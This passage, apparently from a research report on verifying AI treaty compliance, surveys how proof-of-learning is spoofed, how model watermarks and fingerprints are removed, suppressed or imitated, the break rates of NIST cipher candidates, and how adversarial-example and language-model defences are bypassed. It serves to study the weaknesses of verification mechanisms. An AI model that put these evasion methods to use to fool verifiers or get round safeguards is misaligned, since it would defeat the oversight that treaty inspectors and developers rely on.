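A more basic obstacle to using this scheme under a treaty is that it compares logs from rival claimants and picks the best. That makes sense in an ownership dispute, but a treaty verifier normally has one log from one prover, and would have to decide how much accuracy is enough without an honest log for comparison.

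### Forged training data

A prover with a genuine log could try a subtler attack called data forging, keeping the real checkpoints and replacing only the incriminating data. The prover looks for other data that would have produced almost the same update, then claims to have used that instead. Several teams had reported that data forging worked, but they had not checked whether the errors it left were as small as ordinary hardware noise.

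Suliman and colleagues found that the errors were usually much larger than hardware noise. When they replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest hardware noise in two common number formats and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format. A verifier who had measured the noise carefully would have caught these forgeries.

Replacing one example in a large batch was easier. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. But the error varied a lot during training, and a forger has to succeed every time the example appears, which is 200 times in a 200-epoch run. For a language model trained on a single pass through its data, the forger would have to fake only one update per example. Suliman and colleagues' largest model had fewer than six million parameters, so it is hard to say how their results apply to frontier models.

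These results do not make the original PoL secure, because an attacker using the infinitesimal update attack fabricates the checkpoints and the learning rate as well as the data.

A stricter verifier could require an exact match. In one experiment, Suliman and colleagues got no error when they made the GPU perform its operations in a fixed order and repeated the steps on the same GPU. They still got an error of around 10^-6 on a different model of GPU.

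An agreement could therefore require provers to train in this mode and the verifier to keep matching chips in the neutral cluster. This would leave much less room for forgery, but when Jia and colleagues tried fixed-order operations in 2021, training was slower and accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.

### New proposals and cryptographic proofs

Three proposals from 2026 (OVIG, Training Witnesses and lightweight proofs of inference) are too recent to provide much evidence. Even if nobody breaks them this year, each will count only as a censored observation of less than twelve months. PoL was older than that when its designers published their own spoofs. It would also help to record whether anyone other than the new proposals' designers has seriously tried to break them.

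Zhang and colleagues suggested that the prover could instead generate a cryptographic proof that the final model came from running a stated training program on a stated dataset and starting weights. Such a proof covers every step, so the verifier does not have to choose a sample of steps to check or allow for hardware noise. But they expected the extra computation to be overwhelming.

Forging a cryptographic proof normally requires solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. That belief could be wrong, or a software bug could let an attacker avoid the problem.

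A cryptographic proof of training could also be valid without showing how the weights were produced. Choi and colleagues note that a prover can start "training" from the finished weights and take no steps. The verifier would therefore still need rules about where training may start.

These proofs fail for different reasons than PoL, so the five months PoL lasted are a poor guide to how long one of them would last. Encryption and signature schemes are a better comparison for the mathematics, though not for mistakes in the software or in the choice of what to prove.

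## Removal of model watermarks and fingerprints

Researchers have removed or hidden almost every model watermark they have seriously tested. Among the schemes we can date, the median time from publication to first known removal was about three years for those published between 2017 and 2019, and seven months for those published in 2024 and 2025. These times probably depend more on when someone ran the tests than on how strong the marks were, because some of the attacks used methods older than the schemes.

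### Where the verifier looks

To read a watermark in a model's weights, a verifier needs a copy of the weights or a view of the model's internal activity while it runs. If the watermark is in the model's answers to secret test inputs, the verifier only needs to send requests to the suspected service. Watermarks in the images, recordings or text that a model produces identify a file, not the model behind a service, so we cover them only briefly.

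A verifier can read fingerprints from a model's weights or answers in much the same way. Recent papers on language models often also use "fingerprint" for deliberately placed marks, which we call watermarks. Eight of the ten "fingerprints" in the main 2025 test are watermarks in this sense.

An attacker has removed a mark if the verifier's test no longer finds it and the model still works almost as well. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), made this precise for image classifiers. If a model gives *m* of *N* secret answers, the mark counts as present when

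m / N ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold. Removal means pushing the score below θ while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy.

The threshold has to be higher than an unmarked model would score by luck. The designers hadn't explained how to set it, so Lukas and colleagues trained unmarked models to do so, 30 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, the threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme was 15 matches in 100, which is reasonable because the dataset has ten categories and guessing should match about ten in 100.

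Under our rules for breaks, removal must also take fewer resources than training an equally good model without the mark.

### Tests on image classifiers

Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes against a large set of attacks, trying several settings for each. The defender could choose the best settings for the mark, and the attacker knew the scheme but not those settings. The attacks defeated all eleven schemes. Removing the mark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the toughest scheme and at most two for the others. Hengrui Jia, who also led the design of proof-of-learning, developed the toughest scheme with three co-authors.

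The most effective attack was transfer learning. The attacker downloads a model trained for some other task, then trains it further on images labelled by the marked model. The new model learns the marked model's task but usually not the mark. On ImageNet this took 23 hours on one GPU and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 to train a model from scratch. The attack needed at least 500,000 suitable images, though the attacker didn't have to label them.

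Transfer learning combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, removed all eleven marks on both datasets, though no single attack removed every mark from the ImageNet models. An attacker could therefore have used the combination without knowing which scheme was in the model.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined eleven schemes that rely on secret test images, including several of the same ones. Six types of attack were already known, but the designers had tested ten of the eleven schemes against at most three of them, and one against none. When Lee's team ran the tests, every scheme was vulnerable to at least two of the six.

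The researchers then designed adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the owner makes secret images but has never seen them. The attacker trains a second network to generate similar images, then retrains the marked model to answer them differently. One scheme used secret images unrelated to the model's task. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data), models marked this way still gave more than 92 per cent of the secret answers on all five datasets. The adaptive attack cut this to zero on CIFAR-100 and to less than a third on three other datasets. On the fifth, it failed until the researchers changed the mix of training images, which brought the score down to zero.

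How many marks count as removed also depends on the verifier's threshold. Lee's team tested 55 marked models, one for each combination of scheme and dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, 19 of them gave fewer than 10 per cent of the secret answers, and 36 gave fewer than 80 per cent. A verifier could catch more copies by accepting a lower score, but would also accuse more innocent developers.

### Changing the weights but not the model

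Marks in the weights seemed harder to remove. An attacker who tried to prune a mark away by setting weights to zero had to damage the model badly before the mark disappeared. Designers took this as a sign that the mark and the model's performance were closely connected.

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, showed that the connection was weak. The oldest of these schemes, by Uchida and colleagues, shows why. Its verifier takes a list of averaged weights *w* from one layer and multiplies it by a secret matrix *A*. Each bit of the message is then

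mᵢ = 1 if (Aw)ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Reading a watermark from a model's weights works only if the weights are in the order and number the verifier expects. But a network can do exactly the same calculation with its neurons in a different order, or with extra neurons that don't change the result. For example, if a neuron passes the value 6 to the next layer, an attacker can replace it with two neurons that pass 2 and 4, and the next layer still receives a total of 6. The model gives the same answer to every input, but the verifier's formula is now applied to the wrong weights or can't be applied at all.

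Yan and colleagues tested changes that leave a model's behaviour intact against nine published schemes, and the verifier's success fell to chance. The attack needed no training, data or knowledge of the scheme. A related paper from the same group, *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023; preprint May 2022), used a different set of such changes to make the messages in nine schemes almost random.

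Marks in a model's answers have a similar weakness. The verifier checks for odd answers to secret inputs. Nobody uses the model for those answers, so an attacker can suppress them without making it less useful. A designer can try to tie the mark to the model's real skills, as Jia's scheme does, but that made removal harder without preventing it.

Yan and colleagues found a partial defence. The verifier can strip out the extra neurons and recover the mark, but only with a copy of the original marked model. A treaty registry could in principle hold that copy, but developers would be reluctant to hand over their weights. A verifier who had the weights could also compare the original and suspect models directly, and would have less need for a watermark.

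### From publication to removal

We calculated the intervals below and give a range where we know only the year of publication. The intervals are upper limits on the time to first removal, since we may have missed an earlier published attack. But conference papers may have circulated before the year shown, which would make their intervals longer.

| Scheme | Read from | Published | First known removal | Months |
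|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Weights | 2017 | Aug 2021 | 44–55 |
| Adi | Answers | 2018 | Jun 2019 | 6–17 |
| Zhang, marked images | Answers | 2018 | Jun 2019 | 6–17 |
| Zhang, noisy images | Answers | 2018 | Aug 2021 | 32–43 |
| Zhang, unrelated images | Answers | 2018 | Aug 2021 | 32–43 |
| DeepSigns | Internal activity | Apr 2018 | Aug 2021 | 40 |
| DeepMarks | Weights | Apr 2018 | Aug 2021 | 40 |
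| Blackmarks | Answers | Apr 2019 | Aug 2021 | 28 |
| DAWN | Answers | Jun 2019 | Aug 2021 | 26 |
| Greedy residuals | Weights | 2021 | May 2022 | 5–16 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Answers | Jan 2024 | Sep 2025 | 20 |
| ProFLingo | Answers | 2024 | Sep 2025 | 9–20 |
| Chain & Hash | Answers | Jul 2024 | Sep 2025 | 14 |
| MergePrint | Answers | Oct 2024 | Sep 2025 | 11 |
| Perinucleus | Answers | Feb 2025 | Sep 2025 | 7 |
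| Implicit Fingerprints | Answers | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 | 6 |
| RoFL | Answers | May 2025 | Sep 2025 | 4 |
| Domain-specific watermark | Answers | May 2025 | Sep 2025 (partial) | 4 |
| FPEdit | Answers | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | 1 |
| EditMF | Answers | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | 1 |

The median time to a break is between 32 and 40 months for the nine schemes from 2017 to 2019, and seven months for the schemes from 2024 and 2025. The second figure excludes the domain-specific watermark, which the attackers only partly defeated.

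Some dates are debatable. A 2019 paper reported that an attacker could disable Uchida's mark by writing a new one over it. Counting that attack would cut the mark's survival to between 13 and 35 months. We use the later date because Lukas and colleagues found only one model modification that removed this mark, and it was not overwriting. The June 2019 entries come from an attack that Lukas's team re-tested successfully on those two schemes but not on Zhang's other two. Lee's first preprint came out in June 2021, so some of the August 2021 removal dates may be two months too late. We left out two of the eleven schemes Lukas's team tested, because one has only a late journal date and Jia's was still awaiting formal publication when the team removed it.

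The removal dates for all twenty rows of the table come from only four papers. Ten schemes have the same date because one team attacked them all in one project. FPEdit and EditMF lasted one month because they came out just before that project did, so their short survival doesn't mean they were twenty times weaker than Instructional Fingerprinting.

The older schemes may never have been secure. A 2010 handbook described transfer learning seven years before Uchida's scheme appeared. In Lukas's tests, transfer learning removed at least eight of the eleven marks on both datasets. Anyone who had tried it on those marks when they were new would probably have succeeded, so the three-year median mostly measures how long it took for someone to try.

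### Marks in language models

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reported the ten removals in September 2025. It considered a dishonest company that sells access to its copy of a marked model. The company knows how the scheme works but not the secret inputs, and has no other model of the same quality.

In their best results, the team bypassed every secret input for eight of the schemes, 94 per cent for EditMF and 65 per cent for the domain-specific watermark. EditMF was more resistant on a Llama model, where about 70 per cent of the checks failed. The eight schemes included Perinucleus, which Nasery and several of the same colleagues had published seven months earlier.

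Most of the schemes train the model to memorise an exact answer to a secret input. The model then gives that answer an unusually high probability, which the company can detect and use to block it. If the secret reply is "Paris", for example, the company's software makes the model choose another word whenever "Paris" is almost certain to come next. A verifier can respond by looking for "Paris" anywhere in the reply, but the company can then block the word for longer. In most of the tests, these attacks made the model less than 10 per cent worse at ordinary tasks.

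An attacker can spot a watermark when the model gives the marked answers with high confidence. Lowering that confidence makes the mark harder to spot, but ordinary fine-tuning is then more likely to erase it.

RoFL and ProFLingo, the two true fingerprints in the test, fail instead because their secret inputs contain strings of apparently random characters. A small language model can detect that these inputs are unnatural and refuse to answer them.

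These attacks hide the marks and leave them in the model, so an inspector with the weights could still find them by running the secret inputs. But a verifier who can only send requests over the internet would take the service for an unrelated model. This also counts as a failure of the fourth grade under our rules, because the verifier accepts false evidence.

In January, *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reported two more attacks that work without changing the weights. They suppressed 90 to 100 per cent of the marked answers in three schemes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning removed none.

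Some new schemes still assume a less capable opponent. *SIF* (2026), a scheme for models that handle both images and text, calls removal "unrealistic" because the verifier uses only a few secret inputs and can mix them with normal requests. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes that the attacker may know that a model has a mark but not what form it takes. This is a poor assumption for a treaty, because both sides would have to agree on the verification method, so the prover would know how it worked.

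### Keeping the test inputs secret

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) makes the more realistic assumption that the attacker knows everything about its fingerprint, TrFP, except the test inputs.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which changes the model's internal representation of the text. TrFP measures how large those changes are. If *h* is the list of numbers entering a layer and *d* is the change the layer makes, one of its measurements is

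ρ = ‖d‖ / ‖h‖.

Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change these lengths, so it doesn't defeat TrFP as it did many older marks in the weights. In tests on 56 models from seven families, TrFP correctly identified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. Three older fingerprints that compare internal representations did much worse. One of them, REEF, classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, which would have led to false accusations under a treaty.

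Tang and colleagues then attacked their own scheme by training two models to look unrelated to their originals while keeping their skills. The attacker used 200 questions from one public dataset and the verifier used 200 from another. The similarity score fell towards −1, the lowest possible, on the attacker's questions, but stayed above the 0.5 threshold throughout on the verifier's.

This is better evidence than most designers provide, but the scheme is only two months old and its designers ran the test themselves. The attacker also trained on questions about truthfulness, while the verifier's questions came from a dataset about toxic language. We don't know whether the fingerprint would survive if the attacker guessed what kind of questions the verifier would use.

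Keeping the inputs secret could be difficult, because the verifier has to run them through the suspect model and record its internal activity. If this happens on the prover's computers, the prover can copy the inputs and train against them before the next inspection. Running the check on a neutral cluster would help, as would using new inputs each time. TrFP suits frequent changes of inputs, because it needs only 100 to 200 of them and worked with all five datasets that Tang and colleagues tried.

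### Passing one model off as another

A dishonest prover may also want its model to look like a different one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studied companies that charge for a strong model but secretly serve a cheaper one. Its attack, GhostPrint, fine-tunes the cheaper model to imitate the strong one on the kinds of questions customers use to check which model they are getting, though the attacker doesn't know the exact questions.

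The table shows how often each model passed as the stronger one in three published tests.

| Model served | Claimed model | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | Gemma 7B | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 2B, GhostPrint | Gemma 7B | 95% | 59% | 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, original | Qwen2 7B | 4% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, GhostPrint | Qwen2 7B | 76% | 71% | 40% |
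| Phi-3 Mini, original | Phi-3 Medium | 6% | 29% | 43% |
| Phi-3 Mini, GhostPrint | Phi-3 Medium | 80% | 64% | 60% |

LLMmap identifies a model using a small set of questions designed for that purpose, so an imitator has little to learn. A model imitating Gemma passed slightly more often than the real Gemma, which passed 92 per cent of the time. When the imitator and its target came from different model families, the imitator passed at most 6 per cent of the time. Model Equality Testing, which compares the statistics of many answers to general questions, was much harder to fool. All of these models are small by current standards.

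Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a small model with only limited fine-tuning cannot match a larger one on every possible input. A verifier who asks enough varied questions should therefore be able to detect the imitation. Under a treaty, however, a developer might want a powerful unregistered model to pass as a weaker, approved one. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes the imitator has less capacity than the model it imitates.

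### Marks on images and text

Marks on outputs are easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker has to preserve only one file, not a working model. At the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the "Erasing the Invisible" contest asked teams to remove hidden marks from images. The organisers scored both how many marks remained and how good the images still looked, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). Teams knew the marking method in one track but not in the other. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry that removed the marks from all 150 of its test images and came fifth out of 65.

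Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein showed in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (May 2026) that adding a second watermark to an image often erases the first. They tested eight schemes as the original watermark and six as the added one on two sets of images, for 96 combinations. Applying StegaStamp, Pixel Seal or Video Seal a second time almost completely erased the first mark. ZoDiac and RoSteALS held up best, with at least half of their marks still detectable after any single attack.

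An attacker who doesn't know which watermarking scheme an image uses can train a classifier to identify it. The one Bulychev and colleagues trained was right 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When they used its result to choose which second watermark to add, the share of message bits that the verifier read correctly fell by 25 to 48 per cent. Guessing would get half the bits right, so a 48 per cent drop is close to complete erasure. The second watermark also lets the attacker claim to have made the image.

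Text watermarks usually make a model slightly favour certain words after others, following a secret list. The domain-specific watermark in the longer table is meant to do this for one subject, such as medicine. Nasery and colleagues could partly reconstruct the list because the model showed the same word preferences in its answers on other subjects. The watermark still resisted their attacks better than the memorised answers did, perhaps because the verifier looks for a pattern across a whole passage rather than one exact reply.

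### The case for using marks anyway

Removing a watermark by transfer learning requires a lot of suitable data, and on ImageNet it took almost a quarter of the original training time. If the same proportion held for a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, removal would cost $23 million. That might deter a small company but probably not a state. Anyone who only needs to fool a remote verifier can suppress the watermarked answers without retraining the model.

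Some attacks also require knowledge of the scheme. MEraser, an older method that *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* used for comparison, removes almost every mark but needs different settings for each scheme. An attacker who doesn't know which scheme was used may struggle to choose settings that remove the mark without damaging the model. This obstacle would mostly disappear under a treaty that publishes its methods.

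A more serious problem is that the developer who marks a model normally also has the unmarked version. Lee and colleagues suggest using this in court, where a judge could ask both sides for an unmarked version and only the true owner would have one. Under a treaty, however, a dishonest developer could register the marked version and secretly deploy the unmarked one, without losing accuracy or having to remove the mark. Watermarks are therefore much better suited to tracing copies that others have taken than to checking the developer itself.

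Watermarks and fingerprints can also catch people who don't try very hard to avoid detection. In 2024 a team released a model called Llama3-V without saying that it was based on an existing Chinese model. According to Nasery and colleagues, people compared the two models' answers, and the team eventually withdrew its model. Many violators might be similarly careless, especially companies that download a registered model, fine-tune it and ignore the conditions on its use. Since ordinary fine-tuning left all three of the language-model marks tested in January intact, a verifier would have a good chance of finding these copies. A match would be a good reason to inspect a company's computers, but the verifier could conclude very little from not finding one.

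## Break rates in cipher competitions and adversarial-example defences

The last table includes only watermarks that somebody had attacked, so it can't show how often watermarks fail. Cipher competitions are better for measuring failure rates because the organiser publishes every complete entry before outsiders start attacking. A few years later, anyone can count the survivors along with the failures.

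### NIST's 69 candidates

The largest count of this kind is Bernstein's, which covers the 69 encryption and signature schemes that NIST posted in December 2017. Researchers had broken 33 of them by 1 November 2023.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken when round one ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
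| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The first attacks took only days. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that researchers had attacked eight submissions by the end of 2017. A year later, a talk at the hacker conference 35C3 put the number at 22. Under Bernstein's rules, which don't count every attack as a break, 21 entries (30 per cent) were broken in round one, which lasted about 13 months.

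The other 12 breaks came over the next three and a half years. Clark and colleagues found the reverse pattern in ordinary software, where the first flaw usually took longer to find than the second. The difference probably arose because codebreakers had full specifications from the first day and had spent years attacking similar designs. Attackers of a new AI verification device with unpublished internals would have neither advantage, so a first year without a break would be weaker evidence of security for the device than for a NIST candidate.

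Almost all of the 33 breaks were clear-cut. For 20 of them, researchers demonstrated a working attack rather than only estimating its cost. They could forge a WalnutDSA signature in under a second and recover an Edon-K secret in under a minute.

Inexperienced entrants may explain some of the early failures, but a quarter of the schemes that survived round one failed later, including some that experts had studied for years. SIKE, for example, built on a design from 2011. In 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round, and a few weeks later two teams independently broke it. One team's attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core. A later attack broke a larger version of SIKE in 11 seconds, so choosing a stronger setting would not have helped.

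We know of no complete recount since November 2023. Schemes rarely become unbroken again, so 33 is best read as a minimum for 2026.

NIST is also running a separate competition for additional signature schemes. In May, NIST (2026) moved nine of them into a third round: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. Another five did not advance, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026). NIST also drops candidates for being slow or for resembling others, so those five were not necessarily broken. By January 2019, NIST had eliminated 41 schemes from the first competition, but researchers had broken only 21.

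Four of the nine surviving schemes (MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV itself) are versions of one basic design, so a single discovery could break several at once.

### Why NIST's choices did worse

NIST said that security was the most important factor in its evaluation. Yet researchers later broke ten of the 28 schemes it chose for round two, compared with two of the 20 it dropped.

Bernstein calculates that someone choosing 28 of the 48 schemes at random would do this badly less than once in 100 tries. We think this overstates the evidence, because the calculation also requires that no more than 12 of the 48 schemes fail in total, which lowers the probability. Given 12 failures, 28 random picks would include at least ten of them about 4 per cent of the time.

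The evidence is weaker still because some of the schemes are related. Of the ten NIST choices that failed, four were broken in one paper and another two by a single attack. If we count each of these groups as one design, six of the 24 designs NIST chose failed, compared with two of the 20 it dropped. A random choice would do at least that badly about 19 per cent of the time, or 9 per cent if we also merge the two dropped schemes that failed, which were broken by attacks in the same paper. So NIST may have been unlucky. Bernstein also warns against reading too much into the gap, for the same reason.

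If the gap is real, one possible explanation is that NIST favoured fast schemes, which may have less room for error. This is hard to check, because NIST published the features it liked in the chosen schemes but not how much weight it gave each.

The other explanation is that cryptanalysts, the researchers who try to break ciphers, have limited time and may spend it on schemes that could become standards. There is some evidence for this. One team that found an attack on a family of signature schemes worked out numerical examples for GeMSS, which NIST had chosen, but not for DualModeMS or Gui, which NIST had dropped.

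The same attack also worked on DualModeMS and Gui, even though they had been dropped. Like them, several other dropped schemes were closely related to ones NIST kept, so work on one often applied to both. Attention therefore can't explain everything, though it could explain a lot for dropped schemes without such a relative.

New attacks could still reverse the ranking. If researchers broke six more of the dropped schemes and none of the chosen ones, the failure rate for all 48 would rise to 37.5 per cent, slightly above the 35.7 per cent for NIST's choices. But new attacks could instead break more of the chosen schemes, since 12 of the 28 rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points), and attacks on those problems improved every year from 2018 to 2023.

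If the explanation is speed, treaty negotiators should be suspicious of a mechanism whose main attraction is its low overhead. If it is attention, the 10 per cent failure rate for dropped schemes is too low to be a fair guide. Choosing a mechanism for a treaty would also attract attackers, so a design that had gone unbroken for years could face its first serious attacks in the month it was adopted.

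The competition's rules also influenced which attacks researchers looked for. Every submission was supposed to resist quantum computers, but none of the breaks used a quantum attack. NIST had set one security threshold for ordinary computers and another for quantum ones, and for almost all the submissions, the best known attacks were closer to beating the ordinary threshold. Researchers therefore had good reason to work on attacks for ordinary computers. One team found a faster method for lattice problems and estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks, but stressed that this didn't affect the submissions' official security levels. Nobody published a detailed estimate of the resources the quantum version would need until years later.

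Something similar could happen if a treaty lists the attacks that its mechanisms must withstand. Academics would probably test those attacks first, while a state that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to try others.

### AES and the HB family

Fifteen ciphers entered the competition that produced AES, and about a third were publicly broken within 12 months, very close to the 30 per cent for the first round of the later competition. With only 15 ciphers, however, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 62 per cent (our calculation, at 95 per cent confidence), so the match may be luck.

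The record of the HB protocols looks much worse. These protocols let a very cheap chip, such as the tag on a product, prove its identity to an electronic reader. According to *Disasters*, a 2014 page on the Cryptographic competitions website, attackers broke seven of them (HB, HB+, HB++, HB-MP, HB*, Trusted-HB and HB#), each within a year of being proposed.

Most of the seven were attempts to repair or improve an earlier one. HB+ dates from 2005, HB++ from 2006, and HB-MP and HB* from 2007. In *Pruning and Extending the HB+ Family Tree*, Gilbert, Robshaw and Seurin presented attacks on three of these variants before introducing their own, HB#, which is now on the same list of failures.

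The web page is a collection of failed protocols, so its seven failures out of seven do not give a base rate. The seven are also too closely related to count as independent cases.

The HB protocols are still a useful warning about repairs. Their designers were trying to fit security into fewer than 1,000 logic gates, and each new version had to meet much the same limit. An AI verification mechanism that must fit into an existing chip, or run without slowing training, could go through a similar cycle of breaks and repairs.

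### Defences against adversarial examples

Defences against adversarial examples are a closer comparison than ciphers for proof-of-learning and model watermarks, because all three rely mainly on experiments.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Suppose a model f correctly classifies a photograph x as a dog, which we write as f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the pixels such that

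f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit small enough that a person would notice nothing odd. A defence is meant to make the model classify the altered photograph correctly, or at least detect that someone has altered it.

Three reviews each tested many of these defences. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) covered detection methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested defences from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested defences from ICLR and two similar conferences.

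| Review | Defences tested | How the reviewers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | All methods in the first seven papers on detection | Evaded all 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Every 2018 ICLR defence that claimed to work against an attacker with full access to the model, unless it came with a proof | Defeated six completely and one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Accepted papers, one for each basic idea | Defeated all 13, at least partly |

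The last two reviews kept to the limits that each defence's designers had set, so the breaks they found count as second grade under our rules.

Seven of the nine ICLR defences relied on making the model's gradient useless or hard to calculate. Attackers normally use the gradient to work out which changes to the pixels will increase the model's errors, so this stopped the standard attacks. But the altered images that fooled the model still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the gradient or avoiding the step that hid it. Their paper came out in February 2018, before the conference took place.

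Defences kept failing even as designers improved their testing. An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any designers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. All 13 defences in the 2020 review still failed. Many designers had reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The reviewers broke the defences with existing techniques, though no single attack would have worked on all 13.

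The designers of 12 of the 13 defences accepted that the attacks worked, so these breaks are less open to dispute than the proof-of-learning spoofs were in their first year.

Language-model defences have done no better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed all 12 they tested, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another 2025 review that bypassed all eight. Defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data have also proved weak. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple changes to the usual attacks recovered substantially more data from most of the defended models.

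The two ICLR defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model to classify altered images correctly. Even so, the better of the two classified only 47 per cent of images correctly under attack.

Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works, but that it becomes impractical for large models and protects only against the kinds of change used in training. Some other defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can fool the model. People typically overlook changes larger than that, so an attacker can exceed the limit without being noticed. In November, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reported weaknesses in both kinds of defence that the standard tests had missed.

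### A break in two and a half hours

In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of all three reviews of image defences, recorded every keystroke of an attack on another defence. The attack took two and a half hours from first looking at the code to the final break. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, calls this time fairly typical and says the attacks on the 13 defences took similarly long.

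The honeypots defence plants a decoy weakness in the model. Standard attacks tend to exploit the decoy, and doing so leaves a trace in the model's internal activity that a detector can recognise. The designers reported that their detector scored at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Carlini's first attempt cut the score to 0.46, and an improved version cut it to 0.02.

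That first attempt used the same formula as an attack the designers had already tried on their own defence without success. Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them. If experts can run essentially the right attack and still conclude that their scheme is safe, then the failure of designers' attacks on their own new verification mechanism is weak evidence that it is secure.

The designers changed the defence before the final version of their paper appeared, and Carlini did not test the revised defence. We therefore count the original as broken and the revision as a separate, untested scheme.

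### Whether the choice of defences inflates the rate

Across the three reviews of image defences and the two of language-model defences, the reviewers at least partly defeated 50 of 52 defences (96 per cent). This is twice the break rate for NIST's candidates, partly because of how the reviewers chose which defences to attack.

Carlini and Wagner chose the first papers to appear, which left them little room to pick easy targets. The earliest attempts in a field may be weaker than later ones, but a new AI verification mechanism would also be an early attempt.

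The ICLR review comes closest to a full list, but it leaves out two defences with proofs and one claimed to work only against attackers who couldn't see inside the model. If we count those three as unbroken, as Bernstein does for schemes with no known break, the rate falls from seven in nine to seven in 12, or 58 per cent. That is not far above the 48 per cent for NIST's candidates. Researchers reached the ICLR rate before the conference took place, but took about four and a half years to reach the NIST rate.

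The 2020 review is harder to judge. Tramèr and colleagues report that they published results for every defence they initially selected, so they didn't hide any failed attacks. They also took one defence per idea, which avoids counting the same discovery several times, as the NIST figures do. But they chose the 13 from a larger number they had studied, to illustrate each idea clearly, and experienced attackers may be drawn to defences they already doubt. Nasr and colleagues similarly chose their 12 for variety rather than working through a fixed list.

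The sample is biased in the other direction because most of the image defences had passed peer review at a leading conference. The average defence that had not was probably weaker.

A broader sample gives a milder result. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a project that ran one standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended models. In most cases the designers had overstated the model's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points. Despite this serious error, many of those models may still have resisted attacks better than undefended ones.

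These reviewers have never tested most defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers for defences to include in *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI agents can break them. They found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose a defence, but only 211 clearly did so, had public code and differed enough from one another to include. They could run only 46 of these, mostly because the code for the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. By their count, researchers had shown more than 30 published defences to be ineffective.

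Dividing 30 by 1,652 would give a failure rate of about 2 per cent, which is as misleading as the 96 per cent. Many of the 1,652 papers were false matches or small variations on adversarial training. Hardly anyone had seriously attacked the rest, and a defence can remain unbroken indefinitely just because its code no longer runs.

Publishing habits also hide failed defences. Carlini and colleagues note that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish only when they can break many at once or have found a new kind of weakness. A quick break of one obscure scheme may never be written up. But attackers who fail are also unlikely to publish, which biases the recorded break rate upward.

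The attackers are also a small group. Carlini co-wrote four of the five reviews, and other names recur. How many months a scheme survives may therefore depend mostly on how soon one of a few dozen capable people takes an interest, since the attack itself can take less than a day.

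## Calculating a survival curve from the record

We estimate that attackers publicly break half of the schemes in the three families within 26 months. This estimate is based on 37 schemes and depends heavily on the counting rules. Other defensible rules, applied to the same record, give a hazard of 2.6 to 4.7 per cent a month. The calculations in this section are ours unless we name a source.

### The cases

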